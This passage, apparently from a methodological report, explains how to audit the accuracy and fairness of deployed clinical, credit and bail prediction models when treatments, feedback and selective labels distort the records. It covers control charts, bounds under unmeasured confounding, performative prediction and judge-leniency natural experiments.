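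The choice also explains why Ansari and colleagues object that the monitoring methods of Feng and her co-authors apply only when the treatment was new at deployment. The objection holds if the aim is to estimate what outcomes would have been without the model, but not if the aim is to monitor untreated risk, because then it doesn't matter whether doctors used the treatment before deployment.

### A control chart for untreated patients

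Feng and her co-authors test whether a model's accuracy has changed, which is easier than measuring the accuracy itself. They use a control chart, a tool developed in factories to detect when a production process goes wrong. The chart tracks a number that stays small while the process is stable, and raises an alarm when the number crosses a limit.

Their version is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. An initial group of untreated patients shows how often the event follows each score. For every later untreated patient, the chart adds the outcome (1 or 0) minus the expected risk. If the expected risk is 20%, a patient with the event adds 0.8 and a patient without it subtracts 0.2, so the sum stays near zero on average. If the true risk rises to 30%, the sum grows by 0.1 per patient, or about 10 after 100 patients. Nobody knows when a change might begin, so the chart tries every possible starting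 point s and keeps the largest total:

C(t) = max over s of ‖ Σ (Yᵢ − pᵢ) Zᵢ ‖, summing over patients from s to t.

Here pᵢ is the expected risk, estimated only from earlier patients. Zᵢ contains the model's score and a constant, so the chart can also detect changes that mainly affect high or low scores. The limit comes from simulating many series of outcomes in which nothing has changed. In most experiments, the target was a 10% chance of any false alarm during the monitoring period. The chance of a false alarm exceeded this target when the initial group was small, which would be a problem for an auditor who wanted a separate chart for a minority group.

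Monitoring only untreated patients introduces selection bias, which changes whenever clinicians' habits do. In the two-group example, suppose clinicians treat 75% of flagged patients. The model is then wrong about 60 of the 820 untreated patients, or 7.3%. If clinicians lose trust in the model and treat only 25%, it is wrong about 100 of the 940 untreated patients, or 10.6%. A chart of the error rate would move towards an alarm even though the model works as well as before. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues where clinicians' trust changed halfway through, an ordinary chart of the error rate produced far too many false alarms.

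They solve this by comparing patients with the same score, or at least the same flag. In the example, two thirds of untreated flagged patients have the event, whether clinicians treat 25% or 75% of all flagged patients. Feng and colleagues prove that a standard chart is valid for such comparisons if treatment is as good as random among patients with the same score. If doctors also use other recorded facts, such as age, the chart must compare patients who match on those too.

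They also prove that the chart can tolerate some unmeasured confounding. Suppose doctors treat the sicker patients among those with a score of 50%, so that only 40% of the untreated ones have the event. If that figure later rises to 50%, and doctors still select patients in the same way, the average risk without treatment among all patients with that score must also have risen by 10 percentage points. The auditor can infer this rise without knowing the level of that risk. The proof requires the bias this selection causes at each score to stay constant over time. In a simulation where doctors began to rely more on unrecorded information just as the model deteriorated, the chance of detecting the deterioration fell by 30%.

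This makes the chart better at detecting new problems than old ones. If a model underestimated one group's risk from the start, the baseline set by the initial patients would include that error, and a chart for the group would not flag it. The paper's experiments cover only the whole population, although the method allows separate calibration curves for subgroups.

### How trust in a model delays detection

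The more closely clinicians follow a model, the fewer high-risk patients go untreated and can reveal its mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, Feng and colleagues simulated three kinds of clinician: those who ignore the score, those who treat patients at a rate equal to it, and those who trust it enough to treat nearly everyone above 50% and nearly nobody below.

When the model deteriorated mainly for high-risk patients, complete trust in it delayed the alarm considerably, because clinicians were treating the patients whose scores had become wrong. When it deteriorated for patients at both extremes, trust made little difference, because the low-risk patients remained untreated and their outcomes revealed the problem. Feng and colleagues also tried a chart based on inverse probability weights, using the exact propensities, but it never detected the change in the published simulation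 with high trust.

In a fairness audit, monitoring may therefore detect the same deterioration later in one group than in another. If doctors follow the alerts closely for group A and often ignore them for group B, group B will have more untreated high-risk patients, and its chart would tend to show the deterioration first.

Retraining also delays alarms, sometimes because it has already fixed the model. After a small change in the simulated disease, retraining often corrected the model before the chart had enough data to react, but when the change was large, the chart usually raised an alarm first.

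### Nausea after surgery

Feng and colleagues applied the chart to real data on postoperative nausea and vomiting, using 2,434 patient records from the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on the records from January 2018 to May 2019, then ran the chart over later records as if the model were in use. They counted patients as treated if they had received at least two anti-nausea drugs, so some "untreated" patients may have received one.

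Monitoring began in mid-December 2019, with the chance of a false alarm set at 20%, and the chart raised an alarm in late 2020. The earlier version of the paper dates the start of the shift to about May 2020. Feng and colleagues suggest that the pandemic had changed who was having surgery and how healthy they were, and note that the department had also changed how it gave the drugs.

That last possibility weakens the result. The analysis assumes that treatment depends on nothing relevant except the score, but the hospital never used the model, so no anaesthetist had seen the score. If they chose drugs based on other risk factors, a new drug policy could have changed which patients went untreated and triggered the alarm without any change in the model's accuracy. When the team retrained the model continually, the chart raised no alarm and the AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.59. Even then, the model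 ranked patients only slightly better than chance, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that a model is useful.

### Choosing what to monitor

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compare several charts on one simulated problem. A model predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days, both with and without a follow-up appointment five days after discharge, and a clinician decides whether to schedule one. The charts differ in what they check:

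| What the chart checks | Needs overlap | Examines subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Average positive and negative predictive values | Yes | No |
| Predictive values in each named subgroup | Yes | Yes |
| Overconfident predictions in any named subgroup | No | Yes |

A prediction is overconfident if it is more extreme than the true risk, such as 90% for patients who are readmitted 70% of the time. Each chart came in two versions, one using clinicians' decisions and the other using appointments assigned at random with known probabilities. The researchers added a naive chart that ignored the effect of treatment, and tested all seven in 12 settings. The settings differed in the size of the deterioration, the patients it affected and whether it concerned outcomes with or without an appointment.

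The naive chart was the fastest to raise an alarm when the model deteriorated for all patients, but only because treatment had already lowered the observed precision at deployment and pushed the chart towards an alarm. In other settings, it was among the slowest. Among the charts that handled treatment correctly, the one for overconfidence was consistently the most likely to detect a problem, and its advantage tended to be larger when the deterioration was small or affected fewer patients. It doesn't need to estimate propensities, so changes in clinicians' habits don't invalidate it, but it still assumes no unmeasured confounding. Its alarms are also harder to interpret, since they may mean that the model was poorly calibrated for some small group all along.

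Randomly assigning appointments sped up detection when the model's predictions had deteriorated for an option that clinicians rarely chose, but slowed detection when they usually chose that option. It made little difference for the overconfidence chart.

This is the only monitoring study here that examines subgroups in its experiments. The subgroups are ranges of two invented patient variables, so the study doesn't show how the charts would perform for real groups defined by race, sex or age. It does show that a subgroup chart loses power as the auditor's listed subgroup becomes a worse match for the patients for whom the model deteriorates. In some settings, the model deteriorated for 35% of patients, and this group only partly matched the listed subgroup.

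As one refinement, Feng, Subbaswamy and their co-authors give less weight to subgroups with little overlap, and suggest that an auditor could drop them altogether. This makes the chart more stable, but it would be dangerous in a fairness audit because the first group dropped would be the one that clinicians treat most often, such as group A.

### Telling feedback from other changes

An alarm shows that something has changed, but not whether the model caused it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for distinguishing performative drift, which is change caused by a model's own predictions, from intrinsic drift, which is any other change.

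The CheckerBoard detector works like an experiment. It divides the range of a feature into blocks and gives every case in a block the same prediction, regardless of the cases' true labels. After a fixed number of cases, it swaps the predictions between blocks. If predictions influence the future, certain cases should become more or less common in a block depending on its current prediction. The effects of an outside change, such as a recession, shouldn't vary with the swaps.

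In simulations, CheckerBoard wrongly reported performative drift in up to 20% of runs without any. It worked well despite sudden outside changes unless they came more often than the swaps. It almost always detected all but the weakest effects in loan and water-quality data with artificial feedback added. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class. Standard drift detectors either couldn't distinguish performative drift from outside changes or missed the feedback, since a self-fulfilling prediction can reduce a model's errors.

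The method requires deliberately giving wrong predictions to real cases. Gower-Winter and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unethical, and in a sepsis ward it would mean withholding alerts from patients who need them. It is also designed to detect cases that become gradually more or less common between swaps. That suits fraudsters who adapt to a detector better than a drug that prevents an event immediately, so the method would probably miss much of the distortion that treatment causes. The study does not compare groups of people, and no real dataset with known performative drift was available to test the method.

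### What the law asks for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses feedback loops by requiring developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to limit the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. This wording excludes models that no longer learn, although the treatments they prompt can distort an audit just as badly. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, but doesn't specify whether to judge performance against recorded or untreated outcomes. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties from August 2026 to most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to those in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Health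 Canada included monitoring deployed models in their 2021 principles for good machine learning practice, and FDA draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that manufacturers plan for it. FDA scientists co-authored both papers by Feng and her colleagues, but both carry a disclaimer that they don't necessarily represent the agency's views.

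## Where the treatment correction stops working

Most of the corrections so far use untreated cases to stand in for similar treated ones. A decision system in use can leave no untreated cases to compare, or leave some that differ from the treated ones in ways nobody recorded. It can also change the outcomes of untreated cases. Hospitals face all of these problems, but these can be more severe for lenders and job centres, because software makes more of their decisions and people have more ways to respond.

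### When the system treats every flagged case

In the two-group example, clinicians treated 75% of flagged patients in group A. If the hospital replaces their judgement with a rule that treats every flagged patient, the only untreated patients left in group A are the 760 whom the model didn't flag, and 40 of them have the event. Their propensity for treatment is zero, so each counts once. The weighted records therefore contain 40 events, all of which the model missed, so the estimated false negative rate is 100%, while the true rate is still 20%. The software may give no warning, because only an untreated flagged patient would have an infinite weight, and there are none.

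An outcome model can still estimate risk for the flagged patients, but only by extrapolating. If the analyst fits it to group A's unflagged patients and it predicts their 5.3% risk for everybody, the estimated sensitivity is 24%. If the analyst fits one model to both groups, and clinicians leave some flagged patients in group B untreated, the model predicts a risk of 66.7% for flagged patients and the estimated sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. The second estimate is correct only because flagged patients have the same risk in both groups, which is one of the things a fairness audit is supposed to check.

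Without extrapolation, the records give only a range for sensitivity. Any number of the 240 treated patients, from none to all, might have had the event without treatment, so sensitivity could be anything from 0 to 86%. If the treatment never causes the event, the 32 patients who had it despite treatment would have had it without treatment too, which raises the lower limit to 44%. More data of the same kind would not narrow this range.

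Many automated systems, such as a bank's strict lending cutoff, create the problem by design. Unlike the hospital, the bank is missing outcomes for the people it turns away, so overlap here means that every kind of applicant has some chance of getting a loan.

Automation also makes it hard to satisfy both the overlap assumption and the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. A fixed rule that uses only recorded facts rules out unmeasured confounding, but it leaves no untreated cases comparable to the treated ones. When staff override the rule, they restore some overlap, but often for reasons missing from the records, which can bring unmeasured confounding back.

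Records from before the system was introduced can help if nobody got the treatment then. The auditor runs the current model on those old cases and compares its flags with the recorded outcomes. This works even if everyone flagged today is treated, but it assumes that neither the mix of people nor their untreated risk has changed since.

### When staff override the score for unrecorded reasons

A weighted estimate treats the cases that staff leave untreated as typical of all cases with the same records. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, replace this assumption with a limit on how untypical those cases can be. The auditor chooses two numbers and assumes that, among cases with the same features,

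Γ_low × risk where the outcome is known ≤ risk where it is missing ≤ Γ_high × risk where it is known.

Setting both numbers to 1 brings back the usual assumption. Suppose an auditor of the original two-group hospital, where clinicians treated only some flagged patients, chooses 0.75 and 1.25. Untreated flagged patients have a risk of 66.7%, so the treated ones' risk without treatment would have been between 0.75 and 1.25 times that, or 50% to 83.3%.

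| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flagged patients treated | 75% | 25% |
| Range for precision | 54.2–79.2% | 62.5–70.8% |
| Range for sensitivity | 76.5–82.6% | 78.9–81.0% |

The true figures are the same in both groups, but the range for precision is three times as wide in group A because three times as many outcomes are missing. An audit is therefore least informative about the group that gets the most treatment.

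Auditors can base the limits on a proxy outcome instead of judgement. A bank doesn't know whether a refused applicant would have defaulted on its loan, but it may know whether they defaulted on a credit card. Rambachan and colleagues assume that the proxy agrees with the true outcome equally often for funded and unfunded applicants. If the two agree for 90% of funded applicants, and 6% of unfunded ones default on a card, between 4% and 16% of unfunded applicants would have defaulted on the loan. Auditors can also derive limits from chance differences between decision-makers, such as judges who happen to get different cases.

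The real data cover 372,346 applications for personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. About a third led to a loan, and 2% of those loans defaulted within five months. Whether an application led to a loan also depended on the applicant, since some turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because another lender had made a better one.

Rambachan and colleagues built a credit score from funded loans and compared its errors by income. Assuming no unmeasured confounding, they estimated a mean squared error of 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it. They then allowed unfunded applicants to be up to Γ times as likely to default as funded ones with the same features. The ranges of possible error for the two income groups did not overlap until Γ reached 1.69. Anyone who attributes the gap to unmeasured confounding would have to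 argue that unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as comparable funded ones. People who disagree about the right value of Γ can still discuss whether 1.69 is plausible.

The AUC, by contrast, was similar for lower earners (0.616) and higher earners (0.603), and at Γ = 1.25 their ranges overlapped almost completely. For all applicants together, an AUC of 0.637 became a range of 0.575 to 0.705 at Γ = 1.5. A conclusion about unfairness can therefore be fairly robust to confounding on one metric while another metric shows no clear disparity.

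These limits don't solve the overlap problem. Rambachan and colleagues still assume that every kind of applicant has some chance of getting a loan, because the limits are multiples of an observed default rate.

### Bounds from records that predate the treatment

Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) avoid this requirement in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* by using records from before the treatment existed. They audit the treatment decisions instead of the scores. For each group, they ask what share of the people who would have the event without treatment get treated.

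Suppose a hospital treats 50 of 100 patients, and old records show that 90 of them would die without treatment. Even if the hospital treated all ten who would have survived anyway, it must have treated at least 40 of the 90. The treatment rate among those in need is therefore between 44% and 56%, whatever the doctors knew. In general,

lowest possible rate = (share treated + untreated risk − 1) / untreated risk

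highest possible rate = share treated / untreated risk,

with limits of 0 and 100%. Byun and colleagues calculate these limits separately for people with different features and then average them, which gives a narrower range. They assume that untreated risk at given features has not changed since the old records, and that people in need within each group have the same mix of features as before.

They applied this to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, using outpatients from an American database with 76 contributing centres. Few outpatients die of COVID-19, so the range was uninformative. They then assumed a limit on how far unrecorded facts could influence treatment. Among patients with the same records, the treatment rate of those who would survive without the drug and the rate of those who would die without it could differ by at most a set multiple. For any multiple up to 1.11, they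 could conclude that Black patients who would have died without treatment got Paxlovid less often than White patients in the same position. The same conclusion held relative to Asian patients for multiples up to 1.21.

Byun and colleagues compared 1.11 with the same kind of ratio for diabetes, a known risk factor that doctors take into account. The ratio for diabetes was 1.09, so an unrecorded factor would have to influence treatment slightly more than diabetes does to explain the disparity between Black and White patients. Vaccination and new variants were also changing the risk of death from COVID-19, which makes it harder to defend the assumption that risk without treatment stayed the same.

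### When the prediction acts without a recorded treatment

A flag can change an outcome even if the records show no treatment. Suppose nurses in group A watch flagged patients more closely, and this lowers the risk for those who don't get the drug from 66.7% to 50%. The estimated sensitivity falls from 80% to 75% in group A and stays at 80% in group B. The weights are correct, but "untreated" now means different things in the two groups, so the auditor would report a gap caused by better nursing.

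Outside medicine, there may be no separate treatment to record. A website's estimate of a house's value can influence the sale price, and pupils may do better when their teachers expect more of them. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) treats the prediction itself as the treatment and studies what outcome a person with features x would have if the system gave them the prediction ŷ. An auditor who knew this could work out a model's effects before anyone used it. The analysis assumes that predictions change only outcomes, and that each prediction affects only the person it concerns.

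A log of past predictions is not enough to measure how predictions affect outcomes if the model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features x. Suppose the true outcome is x + 0.5ŷ and the deployed model predicts ŷ = 2x. Every record then shows an outcome of 2x. The records would look the same if predictions had no effect and the outcome were always 2x, or if the outcome always equalled the prediction. If the organisation then deploys a new model that predicts ŷ = x, the true outcome is 1.5x, but the other two explanations imply 2x and x respectively. Overlap has failed too, since nobody with features x ever got a prediction other than 2x from the old model.

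Leaving predictions out of the analysis doesn't help. If outcomes respond to predictions in a straight line with strength α, a model fitted to the old records has an extra error under the new system of at least

c × α² × average of (new prediction − old prediction)²,

where c depends on how steeply the loss rises and equals 1 for squared error. In the example, a model fitted to the old records forecasts 2x when the true outcome is 1.5x. Its squared error is 0.25x², exactly what the formula gives. The more a new model differs from the old one, the less the old records reveal about it.

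Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that any of three conditions can solve the problem, one of which is randomness in the predictions. If a company adds random noise to its scores, for instance to protect privacy, people with the same features get different predictions, and an analyst can compare their outcomes. To evaluate a new model this way, the analyst needs the old model to have had some chance of giving each person the new model's prediction, so small amounts of noise support conclusions about small changes to the model. A lender using this approach would have to assign interest rates partly at random, which Mendler-Dünner and colleagues say regulation prevents.

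Random variation in the decisions made after the prediction can serve the same purpose if the prediction affects people only through those decisions. The clinical estimators depend on such variation in clinicians' decisions.

The second condition is that the model is more complicated than the direct relation between features and outcomes. Suppose that relation is a straight line, but the model predicts ŷ = x + x². Any curve in the outcomes then comes from the predictions, and the analyst can estimate their effect from its size. The proof assumes that the direct effect of the features and the effect of the prediction are additive, and that the latter is proportional to the prediction. If the direct relation is actually curved, the analyst will wrongly attribute that curve to the model and can't detect the mistake from the records.

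The third is that the model gives only a few distinct predictions, such as "high risk" and "low risk". People just above and just below a cutoff have nearly the same features but different predictions, so a jump in outcomes there shows the prediction's effect. To apply this effect to people far from the cutoff, the analyst again has to assume that the two effects add up, which means the prediction affects everybody equally. This assumption rules out differences in the prediction's effect, which a fairness auditor may be looking for.

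Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these results by adding simulated effects to American census data. With a simple, fixed model, using past predictions as an input made forecasts for a new model worse. Under each of the three conditions, forecasts that used past predictions were about as accurate as those from a model trained on the new data. The simulated effects were always additive, so the tests show that the method works with realistic amounts of data when the conditions hold, but not how often those conditions hold. They recommend that organisations log every prediction and change their models in small steps.

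### When one case's treatment affects another

All of these methods assume that treating one person doesn't alter anyone else's outcome. Suppose 200 equally qualified people compete for 100 jobs, so half would stay unemployed without help. A job centre trains 50 of them, chosen at random, and 40 of those find work. The other 150 now compete for 60 jobs, and 60% of them stay unemployed. Treatment was random and overlap is perfect, yet the estimated untreated risk is 60% instead of 50%. Training seems to cut unemployment from 60% to 20%, although 100 people are still out of work. If these 200 people are group A, and group B lives in a similar town without the programme, an auditor would also wrongly conclude that group A has the greater need.

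The estimate shows what happens to someone who goes untrained while the centre trains 50 others, but not what would happen without the programme. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues draw the same distinction between changing one person's prediction and deploying a new model for everybody. In the earlier traffic example, the side road would have been faster for one driver, but not for all of them at once.

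Interference can also affect the decisions. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) considers experiments in which a judge sees risk scores for some defendants but not others. If the scores in earlier cases change how much attention the judge pays to later scores, the decision about one defendant depends on what the judge saw about others. The paper argues that a common kind of statistical check can't detect this, because it reshuffles the cases but keeps the share of cases with scores the same. This problem is less serious for the treatment correction than competition for jobs is, because an auditor who knows the order of the cases can include earlier cases in the propensity model.

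In a full intensive care unit, both problems occur together. A patient's chance of a bed depends on how many others the model flagged that night, and giving one patient the bed changes what happens to the next. The auditor can record how full the unit was, but staff on a crowded night may also give worse care to everyone, treated or not.

Researchers usually handle interference by assuming limits on who can affect whom. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) lists versions in which people affect only others in their own cluster, only their neighbours, or everybody, with effects that fade with distance. For online social networks, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) suggests treating whole clusters of users who have few links to anyone outside the cluster. The job centre could similarly compare towns instead of people. This leaves far less data, since 200 job-seekers in one town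 become a single observation. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) makes the same point about trials of systems that ration a limited resource, where each arm provides only one independent sample of how a policy performs, however many people it contains.

### When people change their behaviour or leave

So far, we have assumed that each person's untreated outcome is fixed but partly hidden. But a system can change that outcome even for people it never treats. Suppose an energy company predicts which customers will miss a payment and fits prepayment meters for some of those it flags. Group A has 1,000 customers, 200 of whom would miss a payment without a meter. The model flags 160 of these and 80 of the other 800. When word of the meters spreads, 100 of the 160 cut back on food to pay on time. Alternatively, the same 100 switch to a more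 expensive supplier.

| Group A, without meters | Before | 100 pay on time | 100 leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 25% | 42.9% |

Every figure is correct for the customers the company has at the time, and a perfect treatment correction would reproduce it. But the fall in sensitivity doesn't mean the model has become worse at recognising who needs help. In the first story, the threat of a meter prevents missed payments just as the drug prevented events in the hospital, and each missed payment it prevents counts as a false alarm. Correcting for meters doesn't correct for the threat, because the threat also reaches customers who never get a meter. In the second story, the people the system affected most are no longer in the data. If nobody in group B had heard about the meters, an auditor would find a large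 gap between the groups and could not tell from these metrics how the system had caused it.

Sometimes only the features change. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of families who buy more books because a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success. If nobody reads the books, the child's prospects stay the same but the model predicts a better outcome. An audit of current records can still measure the model's present accuracy. Records from before the system could otherwise make up for a loss of overlap, but here they are misleading because the relationship between books at home and success has changed.

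Comparing the population before and after deployment doesn't isolate the system's effect either, because it also picks up outside changes, such as the ageing population that Fybish and Susnjak mention. The energy company could look for customers who left and compare its area with one where no supplier used such a model. This would help show how the system affected people, which is a different estimand from the model's error rates.

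### When earlier models shaped the records

After a model is retrained, an auditor who combines records from several versions needs to know which version scored each case, because staff responded to the score they saw at the time. Earlier treatments also make "untreated" ambiguous. Suppose an old model sent a job-seeker on a course last year. Her risk of long-term unemployment is 20% if the centre does nothing more, but it would have been 40% without that course. The usual estimators give 20%, because they condition on her present skills. That figure is right for deciding whether to offer another course. But if the old model favoured group A, that group's lower risk today partly reflects help it has already had.

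*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model will perform on a whole population when its training sample has already reacted to earlier versions. In its example, a navigation company tests its predictions on drivers in San Francisco before releasing them across the Bay Area. The paper proves upper limits on the error. These limits grow with the share of the sample that reacts, so developers have weaker guarantees about new people when their system changes more outcomes. Each round of retraining on the altered sample can raise the limits further, exponentially if the data respond strongly enough.

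In the worst case, the sample reacts in the opposite way from the population. The test drivers behave as the model predicted, so the model looks accurate, while drivers elsewhere do the reverse. Rodemann and colleagues find that the initial model, trained before anyone reacted, has the tightest guarantee. The later records are still useful for estimating how many people will react.

German employment records illustrate this. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature within 14 days. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's average loss on the original population would exceed its loss on the sample by at most 0.3. About 0.29 of this came from the changed records and 0.01 from the limited sample size. The guarantee is loose, since a model that gave everyone a 50% risk would have a loss of only 0.69 on this scale. The data also contain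 no real predictions, so nobody knows whether a model would have caused those changes.

The theory puts an upper limit on the average loss over everybody, but the same reasoning suggests that a guarantee for a single group would be weakest for small or heavily treated groups. In the two-group hospital, treatment changed the outcomes of 9.6% of group A and 3.2% of group B. In the simplest version of the formula, the part of this limit that comes from these changes would be three times as large for group A.

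Retraining may also appear to settle down when some people are still reacting strongly. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data in each round as a mixture. A share w comes from a source that the model doesn't influence, which may drift for its own reasons, and the rest responds to the model. In the notation of the earlier convergence theorem, each round of retraining moves the model closer to the current stable model if

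ε < γ / ((1 − w)β).

With w = 0, this is the original condition. If 90% of the data don't respond to the model, the remaining 10% can respond ten times as strongly as the original condition allows without preventing convergence. A developer could therefore see a stable model and steady overall accuracy even if the 10% were a minority group whose outcomes depended heavily on their scores.

People who don't react to a model can make retraining it easier or harder. Lee and Zrnic simulated credit applicants who changed some of their features to get better scores, and others who didn't react. When the non-reacting group stayed the same, a larger share of them kept the retrained model's performance closer to that of a stable model. When the non-reacting group changed at random in every round, a larger share made performance worse, because each model was already out of date when the company deployed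 it. Lee and Zrnic set the shares themselves and don't offer a way to estimate them from records, so an auditor can't use the theory to work out how much of a change the model caused.

### What an auditor can still do

Several of the remaining options need data that few organisations keep, or some element of chance in who gets treated.

| Assumption | Typical violation | Remaining options |
|---|---|---|
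| Overlap: every kind of case has some chance of going untreated | A fixed rule treats every flagged case, or a bank refuses everyone below a cutoff | Run the model on records from before the system; report the full range of possible values; compare cases near the cutoff; treat some cases at random |
| No unmeasured confounding | Staff override scores for reasons they don't record | Record the reasons; report how strong confounding would have to be to explain a gap; use chance differences between decision-makers |
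| The prediction acts only through recorded treatments | Nurses watch flagged patients more closely, or a price estimate influences a sale | Log every prediction and informal response; add noise to scores where this is acceptable; change the model in small steps |
| One case's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome | People compete for beds, jobs or road space | Compare whole wards or towns; record how scarce the resource was; model effects within clusters |
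| The system doesn't change the population or its untreated outcomes | Customers change their behaviour, leave or never apply | Limit the conclusions to current cases; trace people who left; compare with places that don't use the system |
| The records show which models and treatments came before | Developers retrain on data that earlier versions altered | Store the model version, score and treatment history for each case; keep the initial model and its data; check each group separately |

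## Natural experiments: lenient decision-makers and score cutoffs

Some organisations unintentionally create the chance variation that an auditor needs. A court's rota decides whether a defendant faces a strict or a lenient judge, and a score cutoff separates pupils with almost the same risk. Researchers call these situations natural experiments. Much of the work on them concerns bail, where the missing outcomes differ slightly from those in a hospital.

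### Outcomes that detention hides

A judge deciding on bail has to predict whether a defendant would miss a court date or commit a new offence if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls the resulting records selectively labelled, because they include the outcome (the "label") only for defendants the judge releases. Lenders have the same problem with the applicants they refuse.

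A detained defendant can't miss a court date, so the record doesn't show what they would have done if released. In the terms used for hospitals, that missing outcome is Y0, and detention is a treatment that always prevents the event. A treated patient still has a recorded outcome, although the treatment may have changed it. The auditor therefore has more information in a hospital, because a patient who has the event despite taking a drug would probably have had it without the drug. As in the hospital, counting detained defendants as false alarms biases the audit, and so does leaving them out, because judges try to detain the riskiest people.

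### Comparing strict and lenient judges

Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. The most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100, and a stricter one releases 80. To test a model at the stricter rate, an auditor takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants and removes the ten with the model's highest risk scores. The outcomes of the other 80 are on record, so the auditor can compare their misconduct with that of the 80 the stricter judge released. Lakkaraju and colleagues call this method contraction. It requires no guesses about how jailed defendants would have behaved, but it can't test a model at a release rate above 90%.

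Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made this comparison using records of New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013 and a model trained to predict missed court dates. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed another 6.6% of defendants, which reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. The court could have achieved the same reduction by keeping the most lenient judges' decisions and jailing only another 2.8% of defendants, chosen as the riskiest by the model. The lenient judges could account for part of this advantage if they were unusually good at spotting risks that aren't in the records, but Kleinberg and colleagues present evidence against that explanation.

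Contraction compares decisions, but a fairness audit usually needs error rates. To calculate sensitivity, the auditor has to know how many defendants would commit misconduct if released, including the 17.1% whom even the lenient judges jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues had the same problem when they simulated a policy that released some jailed defendants. They filled in the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released, which again assumes no unmeasured confounding.

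### Extrapolating to a judge who releases everyone

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) estimate the missing number, the average misconduct risk of all defendants, separately for Black and white defendants. If a court randomly assigned cases to a judge who released everyone, the misconduct rate among her defendants would equal this average. No such judge exists, so the researchers plot each real judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the defendants that judge released, then extend the pattern to a release rate of 100%.

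The data cover 595,186 New York City cases from November 2008 to November 2013, heard by 268 judges. A rota assigned judges to shifts, so within a given court and period, the judge for each case was largely random. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being rearrested before the case ended. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants. The gap was 6.8 percentage points after adjustment for court and time.

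Dividing the share of all defendants who were released and then committed misconduct by the average risk gives the release rate among people who would commit misconduct. For example, 20.4% of all white defendants were released and then committed misconduct. If 34.6% would have done so had everyone been released, judges released 59% of the white defendants who would commit misconduct (20.4/34.6). For Black defendants, the figures are 23.1% and 43.6%, so judges released 53%. A similar calculation gives the release rates for defendants who would not commit misconduct. A weighted average of the racial gaps in these two groups is the difference in release rates at equal risk. The table shows the adjusted results for three ways of extending the pattern.

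| Extrapolation | Average risk, white defendants | Average risk, Black defendants | Release gap at equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local linear curve | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

Even the smallest estimate leaves 62% of the original gap. Extrapolation affects the size of this result more than its direction. If white defendants' average risk is 34.6%, the gap disappears only if Black defendants' risk is 51.6%, a difference of 17 points instead of 9. Arnold and colleagues also used highly lenient judges to calculate limits without extrapolating. The gap at equal risk had to be between 4 and 7 points at a release rate of 90%, and between 2 and 9 points at 80%.

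They also tested the extrapolation on a quantity they could calculate for everyone, the misconduct rate predicted from case records. The 95% confidence interval for the estimate from released defendants included the true average for Black defendants and narrowly excluded it for white defendants. This is good evidence that the curves work for recorded differences between defendants, but it can't confirm that they work for unrecorded ones.

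### Measuring an algorithm's error rates

The same judges can help an auditor evaluate a model. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained one on released defendants, without using race as an input, and set its threshold so that it would recommend releasing 73% of defendants, the city's actual rate. A flag here is a recommendation to detain. For each race, the false negative rate is

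FNR = share of all defendants who are unflagged and would commit misconduct / average risk.

The numerator and denominator of the false negative rate both include outcomes that can't be observed for detained defendants, so Arnold and colleagues extrapolate both. They estimate the numerator as 22.6% for white defendants and 21.3% for Black defendants. Dividing by the average risks of 34.6% and 43.6% gives false negative rates of about 65% and 49%. Among defendants who would commit misconduct, the model thus recommends releasing a much larger share of white defendants than of Black defendants. The estimates also imply false positive rates of roughly 15% for white defendants and 17% for Black defendants, but that difference is not statistically significant.

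Averaged over both kinds of defendant, the model recommends release 7.9 points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The correction raised this estimate by only 1.2 points, partly because judges had released most defendants and the model was hypothetical, so no judge had acted on its scores. If a court followed the model, outcomes would be missing for far more of the defendants it flagged.

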